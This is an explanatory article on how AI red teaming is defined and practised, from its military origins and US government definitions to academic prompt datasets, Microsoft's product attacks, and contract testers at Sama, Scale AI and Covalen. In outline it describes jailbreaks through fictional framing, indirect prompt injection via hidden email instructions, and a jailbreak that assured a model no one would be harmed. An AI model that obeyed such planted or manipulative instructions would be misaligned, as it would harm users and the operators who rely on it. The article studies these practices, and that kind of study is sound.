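# What counts as red teaming of AI models, and how contractor testing compares with adversarial evaluation

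## What does red teaming mean, and how did the term come to AI?

Red teaming means testing a system by attacking it as an adversary would, to find its failures before others do. Armies did it first, in war games. Computer security specialists borrowed the term for staged break-ins, and the developers of large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, borrowed it from them. A developer that red-teams a language model usually has people send it written requests (prompts) to try to get it to write something it should refuse to write.

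In current usage, "red teaming" covers both a contractor spending an afternoon typing harmful questions from a list and a specialist team spending weeks trying to defeat one model's defences. In either case, the developer can announce that it red-teamed the model. The term is this broad mostly because of its history.

### War games and break-ins

The idea of red teaming is older than the name. *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical challenge* (Gillespie, Shaw and colleagues, 2024) points to the Devil's Advocate, an office the Catholic Church set up in the thirteenth century to argue against candidates for sainthood. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) starts with a tabletop war game that the Prussian army adopted in 1812, with blue pieces for its own troops and red ones for the enemy, and traces the colour to that game. Gillespie and colleagues trace the colour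 to the Soviet Union. The US military was using the term by the 1960s, according to *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues). In exercises that the RAND Corporation, a research institute, ran for the US government, a red team played the Soviet Union and a blue team played the United States. The adversary was a particular state whose forces and habits the players could study. The red team succeeded if it exposed a weakness in the blue team's plans while it was still easy to fix.

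After the attacks of September 11, 2001, the Defense Department set up formal red team units that often challenged the military's own reasoning. An army school at Fort Leavenworth taught officers to question assumptions and argue the unpopular side. Majumdar and colleagues regard this kind of questioning as central to red teaming, and they object to treating it as a contest to break things. Most people who use the term about AI mean an attack, though, a sense that comes from computer security.

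In computer security, the adversary became a spy or a thief. Majumdar and colleagues date the first such teams at the National Security Agency, the US signals intelligence service, to the 1980s, when independent evaluators played attackers against classified systems. Companies later hired "tiger teams" for similar work. A modern security red team may send staff fake emails or talk its way past reception as well as attack the network, and it often tests whether the defenders notice. Success is fairly concrete in this setting, because testers can check whether they reached a target such as the payroll database.

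### The vocabulary, with one chatbot

Suppose a company offers the public a chatbot and has decided that it must not help anyone commit a burglary. The red team tries to get that help out of it. The blue team builds and repairs the chatbot's defences, or *safeguards*: training that teaches the model to refuse, filters that scan questions and answers, and monitoring that flags suspicious accounts. A *jailbreak* is an input that makes the model do what its safeguards should prevent. For example, a tester might ask for a scene in a novel where a retired burglar explains his trade to an apprentice, and find that the scene contains advice the model had refused to give when asked directly.

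A *threat model* states who might attack, what they want, and what skill, access and time they have. For the burglary chatbot, the attacker could be a bored teenager with ten minutes, or a gang with a locksmith, some money and a month. The chatbot may resist the teenager but not the gang, so calling it "safe" means little without naming the attacker. Security researchers have developed detailed ways to do this. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Hamin and four co-authors, 2026), a draft for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), sorts attacks by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge, among other things. AI developers have often been vaguer. In the six exercises that Feffer and colleagues examined, broad aims such as finding "harmful" behaviour were more common than specific ones.

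Red teams usually report an *attack success rate*, the share of attempts judged to have succeeded. If the red team makes 200 attempts on the burglary chatbot and 14 work, the rate is 7 per cent. Language models answer with some randomness, so a prompt that fails once may work the next time. SC Media's *AI Red Teamings versus traditional Application Security testing* lists this among the differences from ordinary software, where testers expect the same input to give the same output. If every attempt had an independent 7 per cent chance, an attacker who tried ten times would succeed at least once with probability 1 − 0.93¹⁰, or about 52 per cent. Real attempts are not independent, because attackers learn and some prompts never work however often one repeats them, so the calculation only illustrates how much an attacker's chance of success depends on the number of tries. The measured rate also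 depends on the judge. Two judges could score "Burglars look for unlocked back doors" differently, since it could be burglary advice or something a police leaflet would tell a householder.

Finally, a *model* differs from the product built on it. The model is the trained network that produces the text. The product is the model plus whatever the company has added, such as standing instructions, filters, account rules and tools like web search. Results from testing one may not apply to the other. The bare model may produce burglary tips that the product's filter would catch. A product that reads web pages can run into instructions that an attacker has planted on one of them (security specialists call this indirect prompt injection), a risk that a bare model with no web access doesn't face. Feffer and colleagues found that developers sometimes give expert testers a version without its guardrails.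 Testing that version helps show what burglary advice the model can produce, but it is a poor guide to what a burglar could get from the public website.

### Neighbouring kinds of test

Red teaming is hardest to distinguish from *penetration testing*. In a penetration test, security experts look for holes in a specified system, such as a chatbot's website, login page and customer database. A red team starts with an adversary and a goal, and takes whatever route serves that goal. Feffer and colleagues take this distinction from earlier security literature, which describes red teaming as mapping weaknesses from the attacker's point of view. In practice, the two overlap, since many security red teams run penetration tests as part of their work. Gillespie and colleagues consider the relation between red teaming, penetration tests and bug bounties still unsettled for AI.

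An *audit* checks an organisation or system against criteria written beforehand. For example, it might check whether a company had a policy on burglary questions, logged complaints and acted on them. The security researchers Wood and Duggan wrote in 2000 that red teaming "is not an audit". According to Feffer and colleagues, they worried that people who mistake it for one will share less about possible weaknesses. This seems right as a point about incentives, because staff who expect a grade have reason to keep quiet about weaknesses, and a red team works faster if somebody tells it where they are.

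A *benchmark* is a fixed set of questions with a scoring rule. Anyone can rerun it, which makes it useful for comparing models. Jamison (2026), in *NIST Publishes New Guidance to Strengthen AI Benchmark Evaluations*, describes how NIST separates a model's accuracy on the fixed questions from its estimated accuracy on a wider population of similar ones. Neither figure accounts for an opponent who picks questions because they are likely to make the model fail. A company could ask its chatbot 500 standard questions about burglary and get 500 refusals without learning how it would respond to the novel with the retired burglar. A red team would start from those refusals and look for requests that get past them.

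A *bug bounty* is a standing offer to pay outsiders who report a fault. The company pays for results instead of hours, and participants choose where to look. This attracts people the company would not have thought to hire. But a month without reports is hard to interpret, because it may mean that the safeguards are strong or that nobody thought the reward was worth the effort.

### From breaking in to provoking bad text

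An August 2023 competition at DEF CON, a hacker conference in the United States, established the AI meaning of "red teaming" for many people. The White House co-hosted the competition, and thousands of attendees signed up to attack eight language models. CSET's *What Does AI Red-Teaming Actually Mean?*, an analysis from a Georgetown University think tank, describes challenges such as getting a model to confidently state a wrong answer to a maths problem or reveal a fake credit card number. Participants attempted these by typing to the models and did not have to enter a network.

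In one way, this widened the term. Security red teams had looked for ways to gain unauthorised access or cause damage, but now getting a model to produce an insult, a racist stereotype or a false statement could also count as a successful attack. The red team also no longer represents only malicious users. As Gillespie and colleagues explain, users may draw hateful or biased replies from a model on purpose or by accident, so the red team stands in for both kinds of user.

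The term has also narrowed in one way, which CSET criticizes. If red teaming means prompting, it leaves out theft of the model itself, poisoning of its training data, and backdoors that make a model behave differently when it meets a trigger word. Some companies do test for these, and CSET cites Google and NVIDIA as examples. But a reader who learns only that a developer red-teamed its model cannot tell whether the testing included attempts to steal it. Some experts CSET cites think prompt attacks have more in common with stress testing than with what security professionals do.

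The change of target also changed who could do the work. Breaking into a bank's network takes years of training, but provoking a chatbot takes only ordinary language, and testers can usually recognise an obscene or bigoted reply on sight. The DEF CON organisers removed enough technical barriers that novices, even children, could take part. Anthropic, the developer of Claude, had already enlisted several hundred untrained crowdworkers to make a chatbot behave badly. Gillespie and colleagues note that the harms on the list (hate speech, graphic violence, sexual content and self-harm) closely match the categories of content moderation on social media, for which technology companies also enlisted contingent workers. They see red teaming moving towards outside vendors in the same way, often overseas. *The Human Factor in AI Red Teaming* (Zhang, Shaw and colleagues, 2024) describes a workforce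 that ranges from cybersecurity experts to international crowdworkers, all in what it calls a "pseudo-adversarial role". Some look for security bugs, while others spend their days provoking racist or sexist text.

People who aren't security professionals can also red team AI models properly. Someone who has been subjected to a particular slur may spot a harmful reply that an engineer misses, and Gillespie and colleagues observe that employee testers often lack linguistic, cultural or legal training. Majumdar and colleagues add that real attacks are often cruder than the ones in academic papers. But some replies take expertise to judge. A layperson can recognize a vile reply, but most people would need a locksmith to tell them whether a chatbot's instructions for opening a particular lock would work. Replies about chemistry or malicious software also need expert review, and the stakes are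 higher.

### The official definitions

In October 2023 President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, on the safe development and use of AI. The order, as quoted by Feffer and colleagues, defined AI red teaming as "a structured testing effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities in an AI system", often under controlled conditions and with the developers' help. It added that dedicated red teams "most often" do this work, using adversarial methods to look for problems such as discriminatory outputs and the risk of misuse. The order directed federal agencies to write guidelines for such tests and would have required developers of the riskiest models to share their results with the government.

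President Trump revoked it on January 20, 2025, through the White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025). The nearest thing to a current US definition in 2026 is NIST's glossary entry *artificial intelligence red-teaming*, which matches the first sentence of the revoked text word for word. It omits the second sentence, which mentioned dedicated teams and adversarial methods. The current wording doesn't mention an adversary. Read literally, it would cover a benchmark of 500 stock burglary questions, because running one is a structured effort to find flaws.

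*AI Red Teaming*, from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), instead equates red teaming with "third-party safety and security evaluation of AI systems" and treats it as one part of AI testing. By that definition, a developer's own staff cannot red-team their model, whereas NIST expects the developer to be involved often. Newer federal documents may also use a different name for the practice, because a recent executive order has agencies replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*.

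The value of red-teaming results depends on details the definitions leave open. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* warns that companies taking part in a voluntary federal review of advanced models, under an executive order of June 2026, may face more probing questions about those results. In response to the 2023 wording, Feffer and colleagues asked which failures the exercise should be able to catch, who besides the developer takes part and with what resources, and how anyone documents and manages the risks it finds. For future exercises, they also ask what access the testers have, whether there is a time limit, and whether the resources resemble those of a real adversary.

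Two companies could test the burglary chatbot from the earlier example in very different ways. One gives ten temporary workers the public website and a sheet of prompts for an afternoon. The other gives two former burglars and a machine-learning researcher six weeks, a copy of the model without its filters, and permission to try anything. Both efforts fit NIST's definition. Either would still fit if the company neither fixed what the testers found nor told anyone about it, because the definition does not require the company to do so, although particular laws may.

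## Which activities are called red teaming today, and how do they differ?

In both of those tests, somebody tries to get burglary advice out of the chatbot. Some work that is called red teaming, or that outsiders confuse with it, doesn't involve anyone trying to make the system fail. The table sorts nine activities. "Playing an adversary" here means choosing inputs to make the system fail.

| Activity | What the worker does | What comes out | Does anyone play an adversary? |
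|---|---|---|---|
| Labelling toxic text | Reads passages and marks which are hateful, violent or sexual | Examples for training a filter | No |
| Rating model answers | Compares answers to the same question and picks the better or safer one | Rankings that steer the model's further training | No |
| Writing prompts from a fixed list | Turns a list of harms or methods into prompts and records the replies | Prompts and replies, sorted by category | In part: the tester writes as an attacker, but somebody else chose the attack |
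| Building prompt datasets | Collects, edits or generates prompts, often by the hundred or thousand | A test set that others can rerun | Yes while writing new prompts, no when rerunning old ones |
| Open-ended attack by hand | Talks to the model and changes approach when it refuses | Working jailbreaks and a record of how the tester found them | Yes |
| Automated attack | Sets a goal for software that writes, sends and often revises prompts | Many attempts and an attack success rate | Yes, through the software |
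| Public events | Attempts challenges that the organisers have set, often for points | Conversations, publicity and some public education | Usually, though some participants act as ordinary users |
| Expert tests of dangerous abilities | Uses specialist knowledge to see how far the model would help with, say, a biological attack | A judgement of how much the model adds to what people could already do | Often, by role-playing the attacker |
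| Attack on a whole deployed product | Combines weaknesses in the model, the filters and the surrounding software | A demonstrated route to a target such as private data | Yes |

Real projects mix these activities. A team may attack a model by hand, compile the successful attacks into a dataset, and pay other people to rate the model's replies.

In *scripted testing*, someone else chooses the harms, prompts or methods in advance, and the tester must keep to them. Its most common form is writing prompts from a fixed list. A tester of the burglary chatbot might be given instructions to ask directly, then as a novelist, then as a locksmith, ten times each. She may well find failures, but if her seventh attempt as a novelist almost works, she has to go on to the eighth instead of following it up.

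### Labelling and rating

People who label text do necessary safety work. A filter can't recognise a request for burglary advice until people have labelled many examples, as workers at the outsourcing firm Sama labelled toxic text for OpenAI. Raters also contribute to safety, because a model learns to refuse partly from people who preferred the refusal. Ziems, Zhao and colleagues (2026) count both groups as *data workers* in *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models*, a survey from Stanford University. They distinguish these annotators from safety and moderation workers, who try to expose a model's harms before release. They add that annotators often don't choose the values their labels express, since the client or a project manager usually chooses them.

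In terms of attack and defence, labelling and rating are blue team work. Workers take passages from a queue, and nobody picked those passages because they might beat the system. A worker could label ten thousand of them correctly without learning whether the prompt about the retired burglar in a novel gets past the filter.

The line between red teaming and rating is less clear in practice, because every red team also needs someone to decide which attempts succeeded. A rater who tells the attackers the same day which replies came close, so that they can try again, is helping with the attack, while one who scores last month's transcripts is doing much the same job as any other rater.

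Some research projects are also hard to classify. One researcher interviewed for *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues, 2026) had come across an online forum where anonymous users discussed how to "tame" a social chatbot. The researcher's team collected the discussions and sorted the users' attempts into six types of risk. The researcher thought this could count as red teaming, since the users were trying to jailbreak the chatbot, but also saw it as ordinary hate speech research. Both descriptions seem fair, though the team was labelling attacks that the forum users had made.

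### Red teaming as a search for prompts

That interview was one of 22 in a study that Alvarado Garcia and her co-authors presented in April 2026 at CHI, an academic conference on how people use computers. They looked for people who had published or worked with red-teaming datasets, mainly through Hugging Face, a site where researchers share models and data. They found 107 candidates and invited 76, starting with those whose work had the most downloads and citations. Twenty-two accepted, and each interview lasted 40 to 60 minutes. Twelve had built their own datasets and ten had reused other people's. All had computer science backgrounds, 15 were PhD students, and only three worked in industry. The study excluded work on security exploits and code. It therefore describes the people who make public test sets and provides little evidence about contractors or corporate security teams.

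Of the 22 asked what red teaming was, 20 described a search. One called it "a very hard exploration problem", because the attacker has to look through every combination of words someone could type. If red teaming is a search, a good method finds many successful attacks across a wide range of prompts and doesn't cost too much to run. Five hundred prompts that differ by a word or two would score badly for diversity even if they all worked.

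The other two participants treated it as detection. They first defined the bad output, such as hate speech or a self-contradiction, and then measured how reliably they could identify it. Alvarado Garcia and colleagues attribute the difference to training. They trace the search view to reinforcement learning (teaching software by trial and reward) and the detection view to the study of language processing. Their own figures make this doubtful. Fourteen participants described themselves as specialists in language models or language processing, so most of these specialists must have held the search view.

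How participants got their prompts affected what they counted as harm. Those who reused a dataset usually adopted its categories. Their results were then comparable with earlier papers, but they also inherited the earlier researchers' choices and mistakes. One participant found that the more than 100 harmful actions in BeaverTails, a popular dataset, were mostly rewordings of the same few. Another removed 100 copyright prompts from the HarmBench dataset because he disagreed with its criteria for a copyright violation.

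Participants who made their own choices could be just as selective. One mostly picked prompts about illegal acts because fake news about celebrities seemed less serious. Another, building a dataset about social stigmas, kept the ones that looked reasonable to his team and to people living in the United States. A few collected attempts from other people, for example by running jailbreaking contests or holding test sessions in Spanish and Basque.

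Participants found it no easier to judge the replies. A model may refuse in its first sentence and comply in the next. It may also answer a question about building a bomb with invented instructions that wouldn't work, and participants weren't sure whether to count that as a success for the attacker. Two participants had trouble deciding whether reciting an Ed Sheeran lyric was a failure.

One participant had helped run a competition that produced more than two million interactions, far too many for people to read. In such cases, researchers often use another language model as the judge. A participant who used three automatic judges complained that a language-model judge could score the same prompt differently on different runs. Eight of the 22 included some human checking, but most participants had no particular criteria for choosing the checkers. That makes attack success rates from this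 kind of work less reliable.

The study also found large gaps in what people tested. Nineteen participants worked only with single question-and-answer exchanges, although a request that a model refuses may succeed if the user disguises its purpose over a longer conversation. None had worked on red teaming with experts from outside computer science, and one remarked that it would take a professional to say whether instructions for making poison gas were accurate. Participants also rarely asked who might be harmed, so their datasets had no obvious place for a reply that would be harmless to most adults but dangerous to a distressed teenager.

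Alvarado Garcia and her co-authors recommend that testers build scenarios around particular groups of users, bring in subject experts, and assess whole conversations. They study human-computer interaction and are recommending their own field's methods, which is a reason to discount their advice somewhat. But the count of 19 out of 22 doesn't depend on accepting that advice.

Calling a dataset red teaming is also problematic because reusing a prompt differs from inventing one. The person who invents a prompt to get past a model's refusals is acting as an adversary. If another laboratory then downloads that prompt and runs it against a different model, it is using the red team's work as a benchmark, because nobody there reacts to what the model does.

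### Attacking whole products

Microsoft's AI Red Team, which the company set up in 2018, distinguishes red teaming from safety benchmarking. In *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products*, Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues (2025) describe more than 80 operations the team had carried out by October 2024, on models and on the applications built around them. They argue that safety benchmarks, which other teams at Microsoft run, measure harms that somebody has already defined. Red teaming takes far more human effort, but it can find a new kind of harm, or one that arises only in a particular setting.

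In their example of persuasion, the team wanted to know whether a new model could talk people into risky behaviour, which a benchmark of familiar harms would not have shown. The team jailbroke the model by assuring it in a prompt that no user would be harmed, gave it some persuasion techniques, and connected it to speech-to-text and text-to-speech software. This produced a working prototype of an automated scammer that could hold a spoken conversation.

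The team describes each attack under five headings: the system, the actor, the methods, the weakness and the impact. Suppose an assistant summarises a user's emails, and a scammer sends the user an email containing a hidden instruction to display a malicious link. The system is the assistant, the actor is the scammer and the method is the hidden instruction. The weakness is that language models have difficulty distinguishing their operator's instructions from the text they are processing. The impact might be stolen data or malware on the user's computer.

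Bullwinkel and colleagues recommend planning an operation by starting with the impact and working backwards. The same model could help someone write stories or summarise patient records, and a mistake in a patient summary would matter more than one in a story. A tester who starts with a favourite jailbreak may never ask what the model is for.

Testing with a dataset of prompts would have missed several of their findings. In one operation, the team used prompts in a language with little training data to discover the names of an application's internal functions. They then planted instructions that made the application generate a script calling those functions, and ran the script to extract private user data. In another, an application that processed video had a flaw unrelated to the language model. It relied on an outdated component, so a specially made video file could have given an attacker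 access to internal resources.

Most of the attacks were technically simple. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that simple methods often worked as well as, or better than, the gradient-based attacks that academic researchers often use. Gradient-based attacks calculate from a model's internal workings which input is most likely to make it fail. They usually require full access to the model, which outsiders rarely have with a commercial product. One model that read both text and images refused most illegal requests sent as text, but often complied when the team overlaid the same sort of request on an image.

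The team automates some of its work with PyRIT, its free software, which rewrites prompts, runs multi-step attacks and scores the replies. This also helps the team estimate how often a failure occurs. But people still have to decide what would count as harm. A language model can usually recognise hate speech, but the team consults experts on medicine or chemical weapons.

Microsoft's scheme widens the definition of red teaming by including actors who are not hostile. Some operations simulated a grieving or suicidal person seeking advice, to see how a chatbot would respond. Bullwinkel and colleagues suggest that harmful content is probably worse when an innocent user encounters it by accident than when an attacker elicits it. This seems right, since the attacker wanted the content.

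One of the team's cases makes its distinction between red teaming and benchmarking harder to maintain. The team asked an image generator for pictures of people such as a secretary and a boss without stating anyone's gender. They sent each prompt 50 times and labelled the genders in the pictures by hand. This closely resembles a small benchmark, because it uses a fixed set of prompts to count a well-known bias. The team could reply that it chose the prompts for this particular product, but a careful benchmark designer could also choose prompts that way.

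The paper is also a company's account of its own work. It describes in detail five cases that the company chose, and gives no overall count of how many products failed or how many faults were fixed. The red team only identifies risks, and Microsoft's product teams are responsible for fixing them.

### Letting the public in

AI Village, Humane Intelligence and SeedAI ran a competition at DEF CON in August 2023 that was open to both novices and experienced hackers. Participants looked for 21 kinds of vulnerability, including factual errors, bias and misdirection. They earned points for solving set challenges, as in hackers' "capture the flag" contests. The organisers had therefore chosen the failures in advance but left participants to work out how to cause them. The event produced a public dataset of conversations that had drawn out harmful content, and a bounty programme used the dataset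 the following year.

For *Red-Teaming in the Public Interest* (2025), Singh, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues followed this event and two other public ones, and interviewed 26 practitioners and participants. The report came from Data & Society, a research institute, and the AI Risk and Vulnerability Alliance, a nonprofit that had helped to host the DEF CON event. Some of the researchers had a stake in the practice they studied, though the group is often critical of it.

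One interviewee, a community college student, said that at DEF CON she asked a model about the small town in India that she came from, and it gave her a general answer with nothing specific to the place. She chose a subject that she knew and the model was unlikely to know, to see whether it would admit that it didn't know. She didn't imitate a criminal or use any technical trick, but she asked a question that a security team in California might not have thought of.

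Other public exercises varied in how adversarial they were. In the Adversarial Nibbler challenge, participants looked for innocent-seeming prompts that made image generators produce unsafe pictures. One prompt about people eating fried chicken and watermelon produced racist stereotypes. The AI Democracy Projects asked five language models the same questions about elections, and election officials and other experts rated the answers for accuracy, bias, completeness and harm. Expert rating was probably the right method, since most voters who ask a chatbot where to vote aren't trying to trick it.

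Singh and colleagues criticise these events for letting the public test only systems that companies have already built, without giving them a direct say in systems still being developed. They also say the events can teach people to use the models while staying alert to their failures. That education is valuable, but it is a separate benefit from finding and repairing faults.

### How wide should the term be?

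The main argument for a broad meaning is that red teaming limited to malicious attacks would miss the grieving user, the student from the small town, and anyone who gets a racist picture in reply to an innocent prompt. One auditor whom Singh and colleagues interviewed pointed out that anybody can use these models, so people who resemble the actual users may make better testers than computer scientists. The report also cites the history of military red teams, which used many methods and avoided routine. A standard checklist would have defeated their purpose. The report favors experimenting with ways to find harm over arguing about who can call their work red teaming.

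Security specialists have complained that the term "red teaming" now covers work they consider routine. One said in an interview that much so-called red teaming is just scanning for ordinary problems that developers should have caught before release. In his view, red teams are for "the stuff you haven't considered". An AI risk expert, also interviewed, objected that outsourcing firms were recruiting people with no background in testing, and asked why anyone should trust their results.

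People who aren't trying to keep novices out also make this complaint. A practitioner who worked on responsible AI disliked calling content safety tests "red teaming" because the term implies that a company's users are its adversaries. In its March 2023 system card for GPT-4 (the document in which a developer reports its tests of a model), OpenAI "for simplicity" called everyone who did stress-testing, boundary testing or red teaming "red teamers", but it also called for clearer terminology.

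Using one term for such different activities makes a developer's claims harder to rely on. A hospital choosing a chatbot may read that the developer red-teamed it extensively. This could mean that security experts spent a month trying to extract patient records, or that somebody ran a downloaded list of rude questions overnight. The hospital would want to know which, but it can't tell from the term alone.

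People who use the term broadly are right about what developers should test, but not all of that testing needs to be called red teaming. The student's question about her home town would be just as useful if the organisers called it user testing. The strict security definition could exclude a skilled outsider who spends three weeks jailbreaking a model through its chat window, even though that person is plainly acting as an adversary.

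An activity can reasonably be called red teaming when someone chooses inputs to make the system fail and can change them in response to what it does. By that standard, the DEF CON participants were red teaming, and so was the Microsoft team when it tried to obtain private user data. The election officials who graded answers were not, and neither were the people who counted male and female secretaries. Testers who follow a script fall in between, depending on how much the script lets them change.

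## Who does the contracted testing, where, and on what terms?

*Contract testing* is safety testing by workers whom an outsourcing firm or task platform supplies to the developer. A worker following a test script may never have met anyone from the company whose model she is testing. The same suppliers also provide people to label toxic text and rate answers, and at some of them one employee does all three jobs. Companies, unions and reporters tend to count all these workers together as data workers, so it is hard to say how many spend their time attacking models.

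### From the developer to the tester

In March 2026 SOMO, a Dutch nonprofit that studies multinational corporations, published a map of this supply chain. Silva's *Big Tech sets unfair terms and conditions for AI data workers globally* draws on news reports, union statements and company publications to identify at least 30 firms that supply human data work to Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia. Amazon appeared to use 18 of them, and Google and Microsoft 15 each. The real numbers are probably higher, because Amazon, Google and Meta refused in 2025 to disclose which services they used. Across the industry, almost 500 companies collect or label data for AI.

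The map covers every kind of data work. It shows where developers could buy red teaming (Sama and TaskUs, two large outsourcing firms, both advertise it) but not how much they buy.

The two main types of supplier are outsourcing firms and platforms. Outsourcing firms such as Sama and TELUS Digital typically employ or contract people to deliver a service to a client, often in an office with shifts and supervisors. Platforms such as Scale AI and Clickworker offer tasks to a large pool of independent contractors, who usually work from home. Twenty of Silva's 30 firms have their headquarters in the United States, but much of the work happens in countries with lower wages and weaker labour protection.

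Suppose the company with the burglary chatbot wants 5,000 attempts to get burglary advice out of it. It sends a vendor a list of harms, the number of prompts it wants and a deadline, and the vendor looks for people to write them. Dias (2026) spent a year mapping such offers and describes them in *Data Work Is Too Secretive. Big Tech Should be Held Accountable*. Platforms recruit through their own websites and LinkedIn, sometimes with tens of thousands of job posts at once. The advertisements often give the project a nickname and don't name the client. Workers who accept a task often have to sign a non-disclosure agreement, and the training materials are confidential too.

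A burglary tester might therefore never learn whose chatbot she is attacking or what it is for. This matters more for red teaming than for labelling. Microsoft's red team plans its attacks around the harm a particular product could do, and a tester can't do that without knowing the product.

Dias documented how workers in Brazil classified posts and advertisements for Meta through the platform Appen. They earned about $0.10 a post and had to classify 40 an hour. Some posts were about politics or devastating floods, and workers who lacked the time or guidance to check them turned to ChatGPT for help. Although this work was content moderation, a similar quota in red teaming would give prompt writers good reason to submit many versions of the same idea.

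On many platforms, Silva explains, contractors are paid per task, and only if the client approves the result. One worker quoted in AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Revolution Comes With the Exploitation of Gig Workers* had earned about $20 to $30 on Outlier, which Scale AI owns. Outlier then sent an email about a policy breach, suspended the account and paid nothing. The company replied to AlgorithmWatch but would not answer its specific questions.

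Outsourcing firms supervise people more directly. For *How AI's Labor Supply Chains Fail Workers*, Arends (2026) interviewed a Kenyan woman, identified as Grace, who trained Meta's AI on Sama's night shift. She checked in with a biometric scan at 10 p.m. and worked until 6 a.m. Sama's software recorded her attendance, while Meta's tracked her productivity and bathroom breaks. She said all the other software she used was also Meta's. Meta had close control over her work without being her employer.

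Clients also have considerable power over vendors. According to Silva, a single technology company can account for 14 to 48 per cent of a vendor's revenue, while the client usually has several other vendors to choose from. Google provided about 30 per cent of Appen's revenue when it ended their contract in 2024. Appen then had to cut costs by $13.5 million and dismissed at least 100 direct employees. The US workers on that project had won a pay rise a year earlier, although Google said it ended the contract for efficiency.

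A contractor's owners can also include a competitor of its client. In June 2025 Meta announced that it would buy 49 per cent of Scale AI, and Google soon cut ties with the firm, reportedly to keep Meta from learning about Google's priorities and data. Red-teaming instructions would be particularly revealing because they show what a developer fears its model might do.

### Sama: sorting toxic text for OpenAI

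From November 2021, the outsourcing firm Sama had workers in Kenya prepare training material for OpenAI. Perrigo reported for *TIME* that Richard Mathenge and dozens of colleagues spent months reading and classifying hate speech, violence and descriptions of sexual abuse so that ChatGPT would learn not to repeat them. They earned less than $2 an hour. "We were dealing with serious trauma," Mathenge said. He later helped found an African content moderators' union and, with three former colleagues, petitioned the Kenyan parliament to investigate the outsourcing of such work.

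The Sama project, probably the best-known example of hidden labour behind a chatbot, involved labelling rather than red teaming. It is good evidence about low pay and exposure to disturbing material, but it doesn't show how well outsourced workers can find weaknesses in a model.

### Scale AI: conversations about murder

Training documents leaked from Scale AI and Outlier in 2025 describe a different task, in which freelancers had to write harmful prompts themselves. CTV News' *Gruelling low paid human work behind generative AI curtain*, an October 2025 article by the news agency AFP, describes several lawsuits that workers have filed against Scale AI in the United States. Some plaintiffs similarly said in court papers that they had to talk with a chatbot about topics such as "How to poison a person?" and "How to murder someone?"

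This work is closer to an attack than anything in the Sama case, because the workers were sending harmful requests to a model. AFP does not report whether they could change their approach after a refusal or had to move on to the next task.

The plaintiffs also accuse the company of failing to pay them, misclassifying them as contractors rather than employees, and exposing them to traumatic content without adequate safeguards. Scale AI declined to comment on the cases. It acknowledged that some of its work includes sensitive content, but said that it always warns workers beforehand, lets them stop a task at any time, and offers mental-health resources and an anonymous hotline.

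### Covalen: pretending to be a predator in Dublin

The clearest accounts of contract workers trying to defeat a model's safeguards come from Ireland. Covalen, an outsourcing firm with an office in the Dublin suburb of Sandyford, moderates content and trains AI for Meta. According to The Journal's *Staff at Irish Meta client firm told 400 jobs at risk*, Covalen belongs to the recruitment company CPL, which belongs to the Japanese group Outsourcing Inc, and its staff work in a Meta building.

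In July 2025 The Journal, an Irish news site, reported that Covalen's workers were pretending to be suicidal people or paedophiles so that Meta's Llama model would learn not to answer such users. Khalili reported in *'It's Undignified'* (WIRED, April 2026) that the annotators mostly checked the output of Meta's models against the company's rules, but sometimes wrote elaborate prompts to get around the safeguards against child sexual abuse material or descriptions of suicide. Nick Bennett, an employee, recalled "days on end pretending to be suicidal or a pedophile".

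The Irish Examiner's *AI bots trained to replace humans won't keep children safe online* gave a third account in September 2026. A woman who had worked as an annotator for 14 months said that trainers had to "think like a predator". She wrote prompts to attack the model and also wrote the responses it should have given.

These accounts support one another on the main point, that contract workers played attackers and invented at least some of the attacks. They don't establish how often the attacks worked, how much freedom the workers had to follow up on attacks that nearly worked, or what Meta changed as a result. Most of the workers were anonymous and in a dispute with their employer, so their description of the conditions calls for some caution. But Bennett's description of the task closely matches what The Journal had reported nine months earlier, and Meta's replies to reporters focused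 on the support it requires for workers and its plans for automation.

### Cannes: testing other companies' chatbots

In June 2026 WIRED reported on another Covalen project, known internally as Cannes. It tested OpenAI's ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Character.AI, a service where users talk to invented characters. According to The Next Web's summary of the investigation, *Meta paid contractors to pose as teens and probe rival AI chatbots*, hundreds of contractors set up fake accounts for users under 18, sent the chatbots text and images, and copied the replies into spreadsheets. One round of testing, which ended in August 2025, used more than 45,000 prompts. The project was still active on April 21, 2026.

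WIRED examined a spreadsheet of 3,748 prompts. Hundreds were about suicide and self-harm, hundreds more about eating disorders, and at least 239 involved sex or romance. Many were written as if by a child in trouble. In one, a 13-year-old who was pregnant by an adult neighbour asked where to get abortion pills. Mint's *Meta contractors posed as teenagers to test ChatGPT, Gemini* reports that some prompts were in other languages, including a French one that invited the chatbot to agree with a remark about a bullied bisexual teenager's death.

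The prompts were adversarial in design because they tested whether the chatbots would give answers that their safeguards should prevent. The contractors had a more limited role. NDTV Profit's *Meta Contractors Pose As Teens To Test ChatGPT, Gemini* describes the prompts as prewritten, and a worker quoted in IBTimes UK's *Meta Secretly Paid Workers to Pose as Teenagers to Target Rival AI* referred to "the text they were asking us to test". If contractors generally worked from prewritten prompts, Cannes was scripted testing on a very large scale, and Covalen's internal description of it as "comprehensive AI safety benchmarking" would be fairly accurate.

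Meta told WIRED that testing chatbots in this way is a responsible, industry-standard practice and that it does not train its own models on the results. Comparing products is common, but Rumman Chowdhury, who reviewed some of the prompts, thought a long project using accounts disguised as children fell outside what people usually mean by industry-standard evaluation. Chowdhury, the chief executive of Humane Intelligence, one of the groups behind the DEF CON competition, also worried that safety could become a cover for anticompetitive behaviour. Two lawyers who also saw examples said the material did not amount to soliciting child sexual abuse material or illegal obscenity.

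OpenAI, Google and Character.AI had not authorised the tests and did not know about them, and their terms of service forbid this kind of activity. The secrecy also limited what the project could do for safety. When a red team finds that a chatbot gives a child dangerous advice, the finding helps only if it reaches someone who can fix the chatbot. The documents that WIRED reviewed did not show whether or how Meta used the replies.

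### What is known about other countries

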